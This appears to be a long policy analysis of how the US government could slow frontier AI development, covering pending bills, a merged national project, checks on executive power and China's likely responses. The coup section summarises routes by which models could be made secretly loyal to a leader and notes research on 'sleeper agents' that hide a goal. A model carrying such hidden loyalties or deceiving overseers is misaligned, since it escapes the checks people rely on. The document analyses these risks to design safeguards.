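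*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Semafor reports that Ted Cruz, a Republican, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republican leader John Thune on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. A House draft from June would freeze state AI laws for three years. State laws currently do little to slow labs. California's, for example, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not let officials stop a training run.

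Both the Hawley bill and the Senate draft focus on the release of models. A lab could comply while privately using a dangerous model to build the next one, which is how an intelligence explosion would probably begin.

In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt data-centre construction until Congress passes laws on AI safety and jobs, according to the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank. This would be a poor way to use a lead, because labs could continue their research in existing data centres while China kept building. If China doubled its compute in a year when America added none, a nine-to-one American advantage would fall to 4.5 to one.

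The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, comes closest to what a slowdown needs. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on advanced AI and have complete access to the labs' data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, compared with a maximum of one year for wilfully disobeying a DPA priority order.

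Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause to be their top priority on the first day. Wilkins is unsure whether moderates will agree. Trump could veto any bill until January 2029, and Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override him. A permit system is therefore unlikely to become law in 2027 unless an incident changes Republicans' minds. The Senate draft has a better chance, and its sponsors could make it far more useful for a slowdown by extending it to training and internal use.

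### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In a June essay, Amodei asked Congress for a power to block the deployment of models that outside testing had found unacceptably risky. The essay, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), limited the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The Commerce Department shut down Fable the same month, with no published standard.

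Amodei went further in November. Besides a speed limit, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. The power to block training matters most for a slowdown, because it would cover models that a lab never sold. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so they could see the unreleased models and research records that a government needs to judge whether a signpost has been reached. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Amodei's plan would provide many of the legal powers needed for a slowdown, but it doesn't endorse a long one, and he still opposes a general pause.

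*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks called them regulatory capture, meaning an industry shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge has some basis. Audits and risk assessments burden small labs more than large ones, and Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require. A slowdown imposed on every lab would also tend to preserve the current ranking, with Anthropic near the top.

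Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can hardly verify that, and there are better replies that do not depend on the company's motives. A high compute threshold would exempt start-ups, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Limits on using new models in research would burden the most advanced labs most. Anthropic also has an unusually poor relationship with the regulator it is accused of capturing, which has blacklisted it and shut down its products within a single year.

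Congress could address the remaining suspicion by paying the evaluators itself, leaving thresholds to an agency with its own technical staff, and barring companies from choosing who inspects them. Rozenshtein wants a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process", which would also make it harder for a president to use the same powers against a critic.

### Could the labs move abroad?

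A lab would gain little by moving its legal headquarters, though it could do so in weeks, because American law would still apply to its data centres, staff and business in the United States. To escape a limit on research compute, the lab would have to move the research itself.

The main obstacle to a lab moving abroad to escape a slowdown is access to chips. America has most of the world's advanced AI chips, and no other country has enough spare data centres for several frontier labs. New ones take a year or more to build. The government could also refuse to license exports of advanced chips, including those made in Taiwan. A lab would therefore be very unlikely to move in time to avoid a one-year slowdown. During a three-year slowdown, it might build a substitute abroad, perhaps in the Gulf, if the government allowed the chip exports.

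Researchers can move more easily. If a slowdown looked permanent, some might join labs in London, Paris or Abu Dhabi. They would have much less compute at first, but their knowledge could help a foreign lab catch up. A government could reduce the temptation to leave by setting an end date and letting researchers work on safety with the best models in the meantime.

Current rules also let an American lab expand in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, because November's restrictions on chip exports there exempt American buyers. No general rule stops the lab from sending its model weights to its own data centre abroad, now that the Trump administration has abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered weights as well as chips.

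## Would merging the labs into one government project help?

A merger would end the race among American labs and let one body order a pause. A binding limit on every lab could also end most of that race, without the months a merger would take. The main reasons to merge are therefore the added compute and security, and the case for merging is weaker if the government creates the project to beat China.

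### What a merger would change

Competing labs move faster than they would if they chose their pace together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses top experts in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits the share of compute that each lab spends on capability research, the period can last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an AI Futures Project example, so the results illustrate the effect of competition and are not a forecast.

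In the model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future. κ measures how much arriving a month earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the share of its payoff that depends on winning. With Gan's values (r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075, π = 0.5), the threshold is 0.083 for three labs, 0.043 for two and 0.0025 for one. The best common rule for the labs as a group also has a threshold of 0.0025, so by this reasoning a merger and a well-chosen rule would slow American labs equally.

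Merging the labs would not end the race with China. If a merged American project and a Chinese one competed like the two equal labs in Gan's model, each would still put 11 percent of its compute into capability research, and the risk would stay above 50 percent.

Pooling compute would reduce the share that American labs need to keep pace with China, which a common rule would not do. On Parrack's figures, a leading American lab can match a Chinese counterpart's pace with about 29 percent of its compute. Three separate labs would each have to use that much, partly on the same experiments. If they merged, they would need only about 10 percent of their combined compute. If China pooled its compute as well, the figure would rise to 11 percent, because the United States has nine times as much compute as China.

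The gain in security is less certain. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but would attract earlier and more serious attacks. The government could instead help several labs secure themselves.

One project would also need only one standard for when to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that such a project could set strict thresholds without giving an advantage to a less careful American competitor.

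### Four degrees of control

Proposals for bringing the labs together range from shared rules to public ownership.

| Form | Who decides | Who owns the models | How a pause would start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing with shared rules | Each lab, within a regulator's limits | The labs | The regulator suspends permits or lowers the research limit |
| Pooled compute | Labs choose their research, and a public body allocates chips | The labs | The public body stops allocating chips to training |
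| Public–private consortium | A joint board under government supervision | A joint venture that pays its investors | The board or the president orders a halt |
| Full nationalisation | A government agency | The government | The president or the agency's head orders staff to stop |

Under licensing, the labs stay separate and keep competing for customers. A regulator can slow them all on the same day, but it has to catch any lab that cheats. The labs would struggle to arrange a joint slowdown themselves because, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports, they fear antitrust scrutiny.

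Pooling compute makes cheating harder, because a lab cannot train a large model on chips it does not control. The government could also use that compute to race. Marsh considers a law that would let Washington consolidate compute to widen its lead over China, but is wary because the law might make a deal less likely.

A consortium merges the research teams as well as the chips. Nationalisation goes further by buying out or expropriating the owners, which would be expensive and slow. The post *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* argues that nationalisation is also unnecessary. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet the American government has mostly bought these from companies instead of taking the companies over.

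A government does not need to own a model to stop work on it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026, describes a range of increasingly strong controls, from mandatory reporting to permission for training runs, classified work in secure facilities and finally seizure. It predicts that, unless there is a crisis, the labs will remain private but become more like defence contractors.

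### Proposals for a national project

The best-known proposal comes from Aschenbrenner, who predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily", perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and to work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

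Aschenbrenner wanted the project to win the race, but also saw it as a way to use a lead to slow down. Private labs would have to coordinate before any of them could slow down without falling behind, whereas the leaders of a project with a single chain of command could decide to delay a training run by three months. Elsewhere in the series, he suggested that the leader might need to give up part of its lead for a six-month delay during the intelligence explosion. He thought regulation would be too slow for a period when the facts changed every week.

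In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes its purpose as "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. It would be hard to pursue that goal while slowing AI development.

The consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year studying how a government project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces operators. In its report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) conclude that the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee the project, because the department has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. Most of the specialists they asked doubted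 that the government could run the project day to day, so Harris and Harris propose a partnership in which the labs do the research and officials supervise it, watching security, control of the AI and the chain of command most closely.

Private investors would pay for much of the work and receive profits from any models the project could safely sell. The government would fund security, oversight and control research, which investors have little reason to support. Harris and Harris doubted that Washington could pay for everything. They pointed out that the $300 billion big technology companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025 equaled almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. This year's $670 billion would be roughly two fifths.

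Harris and Harris want the project to be able to halt if there is a serious security breach, if evidence emerges that people could not control a superintelligence, or if oversight begins to fail. They also want America to have the option of not building superintelligence at all. But they make a large lead over China the top priority and say the project would need offensive operations against Chinese AI from the start. Their plan is therefore closer to the sabotage plan than to a government-led slowdown.

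### A project with brakes

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development, and asks how it could do so more safely. She promises four priorities but sets out three: continuing to assess how hard alignment is, keeping the option of abandoning the race, and planning from the beginning for what happens after AGI.

Its seven safety features are channels for reporting danger, rules for pausing, a board with binding powers, internal auditors and risk monitors, a team that tracks rival countries, research into verifying a treaty, and limits on research by AI systems. The pause rules are based on Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by going to one designated person, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not talk them out of stopping.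 Staff might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior staff. The board would have the final say, though the president could also order an immediate halt.

The project would stop by default at several checkpoints, including before a training run and before staff used a new model in their own research. To continue, researchers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe. If the board had seven members and required five votes, three doubters could keep the project paused. This favours caution much more than a rule that lets the project continue unless a majority votes to stop it.

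Congress would create the board, and its members would be civilian technical experts. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a model for appointments. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. The AI board would need stronger powers, because the Department of Energy can reject the nuclear board's recommendations.

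### New reasons to take over the labs

Later proposals differ on who should run the project and why. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours an American-led partnership with allies, arguing that a purely national project would make other countries fear for their security. An allied project would be less secure than a national one but more secure than a company. Chipmaking allies might also ask for a say in a slowdown, and the partnership could give them one.

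In 2026 the idea spread beyond national security circles. The Cairo Review reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and that in June Trump showed interest in government stakes in the leading labs. A minority stake would not let the government stop research unless it came with special voting rights. The August essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes a government takeover if investors lose faith in the two companies. In November the journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urging the American left to support expropriation.

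These proposals are mostly about wealth, jobs and power, so a government could adopt any of them without slowing the labs. Opponents reject the whole approach. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes calls for central control as a familiar reaction to every major new technology.

Washington has adopted something less strict than licensing. Gan notes that September's White House accord carries no penalties and does not limit how fast labs move, so each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

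### Could a project built to win stop?

Forethought warns that centralising could make a pause less likely even if it gave America a larger lead. A president who had asked Congress for large sums to beat China would find it hard to justify pausing the project while China caught up.

The Manhattan Project is the obvious precedent for a merged project. The US Army ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, but companies and universities operated most of the sites under contract. It therefore resembled a consortium more than a nationalised industry. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945. The project tested its first bomb ten weeks later, and the United States dropped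 two on Japan in August.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because America was still at war with Japan. Roosevelt and Churchill had discussed using the bomb against Japan in September 1944, so Germany's defeat removed the scientists' main reason for the project but not the government's. The stronger evidence is that after Japan surrendered, many scientists went home but the project kept making bombs and tested two more in the Pacific in July 1946. By then the Soviet Union was becoming the new reason to have them. A government could likewise find a new reason to continue an AI project whenever an old one disappeared.

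The scientists who objected to using the atomic bomb on Japan in 1945 had no power to prevent it. The Interim Committee, an advisory body, consulted four physicists, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Other scientists opposed the bombing in the Franck Report and in a petition by Leo Szilard, without success. Hastings-Woodhouse's board is partly a response to this history, since its experts would be full members with binding votes.

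A misaligned AI would also endanger the country that built it, which gives leaders a stronger reason to stop than they had in 1945. The Manhattan Project's physicists took one danger of this kind seriously. They calculated whether a bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, and continued when they concluded that it could not. An AI project is more likely to get an uncertain answer about its risks, and nobody knows whether Groves would have stopped if his physicists had been unsure.

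A government that wants a project able to stop should therefore write the checkpoints into the law that creates it, and describe its purpose to the public as safe development. Adding checkpoints later would mean asking the project's strongest supporters to weaken it.

### Researchers who leave, and ideas that disappear

A merger could also drive away the people it needs. Marsh notes that federal salaries are low compared with what AI researchers can earn elsewhere, and that heavy management puts off people used to working independently. Security vetting would exclude others. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, and some of those who failed vetting might take their knowledge to Chinese labs. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, connects the fragility of frontier labs to tacit knowledge,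 which people carry in their heads and a government cannot seize along with a lab's computers.

A consortium that kept paying private-sector salaries would avoid part of this problem. A slowdown also needs fewer people working on capabilities, so losing some of them matters less than it would in a race, as long as they don't join a rival. Some researchers would welcome a takeover. One took Jeremie Harris aside during a lab tour and asked him to recommend nationalising frontier research.

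A merger's effect on safety research depends on what is most likely to go wrong. As an invented example, suppose each of three independent labs has a 30 percent chance of noticing a hidden flaw in a widely used alignment method. The chance that at least one notices is 66 percent, and a merger that put everyone to work on the same idea could lose much of that advantage. But suppose each lab also has a 10 percent chance of building a model it cannot control. The chance that at least one does is 27 percent, and a merger would leave only one lab that could make that mistake. People therefore tend to favour merging if they fear a careless lab, but not if they fear a shared blind spot.

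Hastings-Woodhouse would preserve some variety by giving each line of safety research its own team, but teams with the same employer might still be reluctant to embarrass one another. Forethought points out that competing companies have a reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety work that makes them look responsible. It tentatively concludes that regulation could control much of the harm from racing and that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power.

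### The months a merger would cost

The government would have to combine rival companies' staff, code and data centres while China kept working. If this halved the pace of American research for six months and China kept advancing at America's earlier pace, the US would lose three months of its lead. If about half of China's progress is homegrown, the loss would be a little over one and a half months. The merger would slow AI down, but researchers would spend much of the delay moving and reorganising instead of making models safer.

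A merged project would need a secure data centre. Harris and Harris report that several teams studied whether an existing one could be made secure enough and tentatively concluded that it could not. A new one takes a year or more to build, and today's lead could be gone by then. But starting work before it was ready would gather America's best models in a place that was not yet safe.

Governments also tend to start late. Einstein warned Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the full-scale American effort did not begin until December 1941. Situational Awareness recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first research funding and received only $6,000. Aschenbrenner proposes starting the project a couple of years before the intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo estimates an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and on that estimate the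 project would need to start now.

Licensing could start sooner, because it leaves the labs where they are. A government could impose a common research limit while it builds the secure data centre. If labs evaded the limit or their security remained too weak, the government could then move their most dangerous work into the completed centre. Merging licensed labs later would also be easier than breaking up a national project that turned out to be a mistake.

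## Who could check a government that controls the frontier?

If a government held the only frontier models and barred everyone else from building them, its leaders could use AI for work that now requires soldiers and officials to cooperate. A slowdown does not need such a monopoly, because a common research limit leaves several labs with similar models. But a long pause under a monopoly would be dangerous. A government protecting its lead would have good reasons for secrecy, which would weaken many of the safeguards against abuse.

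### Why rulers have needed other people

Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can resign or go to the press. Even dictators need enough of them to obey. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states have served human interests reliably only because they needed people to take part. If AI could do their work and taxes on AI companies funded the state, leaders would have less to lose by neglecting citizens. Something similar often happens in countries where oil revenue funds the government.

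AI replacements could far outnumber the government's human staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that if AI needs no more computation than a human brain by 2030, a single project could run one billion to ten billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person. The American government employs fewer than five million people, including troops.

### Three routes to a coup

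In the Forethought study, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group or even one person could seize power in an established democracy. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

One route to a coup is through military robots that are openly loyal to a leader. A president is the lawful commander of the armed forces, so developers might train the robots to obey both the president and the law without settling which comes first. The president could then give an illegal order and offer a plausible legal argument for it. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, so a president would not need to automate the whole army.

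Another route is hidden loyalty. The head of an AI project could tell its AI researchers to make the next model secretly loyal to that person. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until the models that design or run weapons had it too. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. This route depends on training new models, so a genuine halt would block much of it while the halt lasted.

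A leader with exclusive access to powerful AI might be able to seize power even if the army didn't already use AI, by hacking the military's systems or building new weapons in secret. The leader could also take power more slowly, using a vast staff of AI strategists and lawyers to win elections, find legal loopholes and prosecute opponents selectively. This would be the hardest kind of power grab to recognise, because each step might be legal. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed and might not carry over to AI.

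### What a pause adds

A pause prolongs the government's monopoly on frontier AI. When labs compete, they usually sell their best models within months, and rivals soon match them. If the government banned all other frontier training, its best unreleased model could stay ahead of everyone else's in the country for years. A one-year slowdown that began in January 2027 would end before the presidential election of November 2028, but during a three-year slowdown the party in power could fight that election with sole access to the best AI for political strategy.

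A pause also gives officials reasons for secrecy. Marsh worries that a plan to build a lead and then use it to slow down would concentrate power, because leaders could claim that they need exclusive access for strategic reasons and that transparency would slow America down. The argument about speed would be weak during a slowdown, when the government is already giving up months of progress and inspections would take only a few weeks. Leaders would have a stronger strategic argument, because anyone who stole the unreleased model could wipe out the lead. Marsh adds that securing data centres against foreign states could make it easier to hide an intelligence explosion from the public.

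Officials would also have a reason to keep their emergency powers. The emergency would end when the models were safe enough, and the officials who controlled the models would have the most say in deciding that. American emergencies tend to last, and one that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later. A president can renew an emergency every year and veto a resolution to end it, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted to end the emergency at the Mexican border.

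But a slowdown could also help the institutions that check a president, by giving courts and lawmakers time to understand AI before it changes again. Much depends on when the slowdown starts. A government that slowed its labs early would hold models that still could not replace most soldiers and officials. If it waited until AI was close to superintelligence, as Alexander recommends, it would hold the models most useful for a coup during the pause.

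### Presidents and company heads

Races between private companies concentrate power too. AI Futures Project argues that even if the winning company aligned its AI, a tiny group, or possibly one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Power is much less concentrated today. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company as much as 1 percent.

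*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the danger grows with the speed of research. The top American labs are close together now, but once AI does the research, a lead of the same few months could become a vast gap in ability. At the speeds in *AI 2040*, a two-month lead would equal ten months of progress at today's pace once coding was automated, and more than 40 years by late 2030. The police and the army might then have to rely on one company's AI to protect them from that same AI.

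Keeping several companies roughly equal would prevent this, but Cotra points out that a tight race leaves less time for safety work. A research limit that applied to every lab would ease that conflict, because the labs would slow down together and a small lead would stay small. So a government-led slowdown is better than an open race for limiting corporate power.

The case for trusting a government more than a company rests on elections, courts and the legislature. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted for the labs' attempt to build AI that replaces people. Amodei says that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) wants public ownership because he does not trust oligarchs with such a dangerous technology. But voting alone might not restrain oligarchs. Hadshar described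 to 80,000 Hours a future in which Americans keep voting while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

Public institutions have power over a president. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and could investigate a Republican administration's AI project. But institutions can only act on what they know. From 2006 a secret court allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The congressional intelligence committees knew, but most of the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended it. The checks worked, but they took nine years, three times as long as the longest slowdown most plans propose.

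In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the blogger nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies and an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes in which only company leaders take control are less likely, at about 8 percent in total, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

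These numbers are largely guesses, but the reasoning behind them counts against a merger. A company that tried to seize power would have to overcome the government, while a government that owned the frontier would face no stronger domestic institution. A consortium would also bring together officials and labs, the two parties in one of the blogger's largest routes to a power grab. Marsh is less worried about the state. He considers America fairly resistant to coups and thinks much of the danger comes from lab leaders acting in secret. If he is right, the government should put inspectors inside the labs, which it can do without taking them over.

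### One project or several

If several labs were at a similar level, each could test the others' models for hidden loyalties. The army could also buy from more than one of them, so that one compromised supplier could not subvert every weapon. Under a single project, only its own staff would have AI good enough to inspect its models, and that AI might share the same hidden loyalty.

A single project could reproduce some benefits of competition. For example, several companies could sell access to its models, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought's earlier comparison of one project with several warns that such arrangements would be easier to undo than real competition. Competing labs give people access because they need customers, while a monopoly would do so only while its leaders kept the policy. Forethought also expects a single project to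 work more closely with the White House, because several labs would have to share the president's attention.

Regulating several labs creates a smaller danger of the same kind. An official who can suspend a lab's permit can use that threat to punish a critic or demand a more obedient model. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic a warning shot. But a lab that keeps its own models and staff can sue, as Anthropic did, and the public can still use its competitors. These checks are a strong reason to slow the labs without merging them, unless separate labs prove impossible to secure or supervise.

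### What the safeguards would cost

A government that is already slowing its labs gives up little by adopting safeguards that only delay work. It risks more with safeguards that reduce secrecy, since a leak could shorten its lead. The table gives a rough judgement of each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Cost in secrecy | Cost in speed | Main weakness in a long slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional oversight | Moderate | Low | Members may see only what officials show them |
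| Split control over models | Low | Moderate | One leader may choose all the people who share control |
| Published rules for model behaviour | Low | Low | A model may not follow them |
| Outside auditors | High | Moderate | Their own AI may be too weak to find hidden loyalties |
| Access for other agencies or allies | High | Low | The leader can withdraw it |
| Whistleblower protection | Moderate | Low | AI may replace the witnesses |
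| Sunset clauses | None | None | Renewal becomes routine |

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought argues that they would still help, because many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Leaders also have a reason to agree to safeguards now, while nobody knows who will be able to abuse the technology.

### Oversight by Congress

Marsh proposes a small joint congressional committee to investigate a possible intelligence explosion. It would have its own expert staff and could demand confidential documents from the labs. Its members would come from both parties, which would make it harder for one leader to capture. Marsh suggests that the committee last two years, so Congress would have to renew it during a three-year slowdown.

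Secrecy could leave the committee with little to examine. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, asked about a plant in Washington state. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. The plant was built to make plutonium for the atomic bomb, and Truman learned the full story only after he became president. A law creating an AI project would therefore need to give the committee a right to enter the project's sites and question its staff without the president's permission.

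Under current proposals, information would go mostly to the executive branch. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would make labs report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only internally. Labs would also send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on the risks of internal use. Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that this department already houses the government's AI testing centre. This could work well while private companies build the models. If the government built them, one part of the executive branch would be reporting to another, so Congress would need to receive the same reports directly.

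The voluntary White House accord provides even less outside scrutiny. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) notes that the accord gives no public authority the job of receiving reports.

### Splitting control

A project could require several people to approve any use of its most dangerous models. Suppose an illegal order needs approval from three of five officials, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of agreeing. The order would go through a little under 1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if one official decided alone. But if the president had chosen all five for loyalty and each had a 60 percent chance of agreeing, it would go through 68 percent of the time. Who appoints the officials therefore matters more than how many there are, so Congress, the courts and the president could each choose some of them.

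Forethought suggests a similar division for autonomous weapons. Lower-ranking officers could each command a small group of them, so that a general would still need the officers' cooperation to use a large force. Extra approvals might be too slow during a cyberattack, but they would do little harm to a research project meant to slow down.

### Rules, audits and fingerprints

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules they train their models to follow. Fist and colleagues say that requiring labs to publish them would take new legislation. The rules could require a model to obey the law and to refuse to help with a hidden loyalty or a partisan purge. Publishing them would reveal little to China about how to build the model. The rules would be hardest to apply in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what the law is.

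Someone also has to check that a model follows its published rules. To look for a hidden loyalty, auditors may need the model's weights, its training data, and the code and records from its development. This is almost everything a spy would want, so the project could let auditors work only inside its secure site, as with safety testers. A slowdown makes auditing easier in one respect, because a model that stays in use for a year is easier to study than one replaced every few months.

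Fingerprinting a model reveals almost nothing secret about it. A computer turns the model's weights into a short code, the fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the weights and can't be used to rebuild the model. If Congress, a court and an ally each kept a copy of the code, inspectors could later recompute it on site and see whether anyone had tampered with the model. This would be especially useful during a halt, when the project's models should not be changing at all. It would not reveal a loyalty that someone had inserted before the fingerprint was taken, or a second model that the project had hidden.

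### Wider access

Forethought thinks the most dangerous option is to let only one person or group use a powerful model, but giving everyone access could help terrorists and rival states. It favors sharing strategic abilities widely, including with every political party, and giving hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical systems.

Cotra would go further and make companies sell any model they use internally. In a race, this would prevent a company from keeping superior AI to itself. During a slowdown, it would also let Chinese labs distil America's best model, which could shorten the lead by months. Letting congressional staff, judges and rival agencies use the model through secure terminals would give up less of the lead, but the public would still have no access.

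Allies could be useful overseers because the president cannot dismiss them. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, America and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against other countries without each other's consent, and Britain consented in July 1945. But a year after the war, Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation. Most members did not know about the agreement, because it was secret. An ally's access to AI would be more likely to last if Congress approved it publicly, or if the ally supplied something America still needed, such as chip-making machines.

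### Protecting the people who might object

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them. Staff could complain anonymously through a representative. She would also consider protecting staff who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The current standard for contractors requires evidence of a "substantial and specific danger", which may be hard to provide for a model that has not yet done anything. Sending complaints to cleared congressional staff would put fewer secrets at risk than leaving employees to go to the press.

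None of this helps if AI has replaced the employees who would have noticed. Forethought therefore recommends that separate teams of people control different stages of development, even once AI can do all the work. A lab that was slowing down could accept the resulting delay more easily than a racing lab could.

### Setting an end date

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. They can renew it out of habit, as the Defense Production Act's more than 50 renewals since 1950 suggest, but the clause still forces them to vote regularly. The clause should leave renewal to Congress, because a president who could extend the power alone would have little reason to give it up.

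The research limit and the government's exclusive access to models need separate end dates. If both expired together, lawmakers who feared a new race would have to extend the exclusive access to keep the slowdown. Congress could instead set the research limit for two years and make officials justify their exclusive access every six months. It could then open the models to more overseers while keeping the research limit in place.

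## How would China respond?

If America slowed its labs without a deal, China's easiest response would be to keep developing AI, agree to more talks and use the time to catch up. Beijing could also match the slowdown, ask for something in return for matching it, or try to disable the most advanced American projects. Its choice would depend largely on what it thought American labs were doing out of sight.

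### Four responses

The table gives a rough judgement of when each response would make sense for Beijing.

| Response | When it makes sense | Effect on the American slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Race to overtake | Beijing doubts the danger and has enough chips to pull ahead | The lead runs out at the fastest rate |
| Match the restraint | Beijing fears losing control of AI and can see that American labs have slowed | The slowdown can last as long as both sides keep to it |
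| Bargain for a deal | Beijing expects to lose the race, or wants chips or lower tariffs | Depends on how quickly the two sides agree |
| Disable the American effort | Beijing thinks America is about to gain lasting dominance | The slowdown could end in open conflict |

A lack of chips is the main obstacle to China overtaking America. Chinese labs can catch up partly by copying, but to get ahead they would need compute that they will probably lack through 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was building its own, and that it was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy, so he had reason to play down China's progress.

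Holding back AI companies would be legally easier for Beijing than for Washington, because Chinese companies have little ability to block their government in court. But matching the US slowdown would be politically difficult, because Beijing would have to restrain companies it has spent years urging to catch up, just when they had their best chance to do so.

### A pause that looks like preparation

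In a security dilemma, one country's efforts to protect itself make another country feel less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when defensive preparations look like offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. Both conditions could apply here. To Beijing, a lab that had paused to study alignment would look much like a lab secretly using its best model to build the next one, because in both cases the data centres keep running and no new model goes on sale. And if superintelligence lets its first owner disarm everyone else, attacking is easier than defending, and it would be too dangerous for Beijing to wait to find out what the lab was doing.

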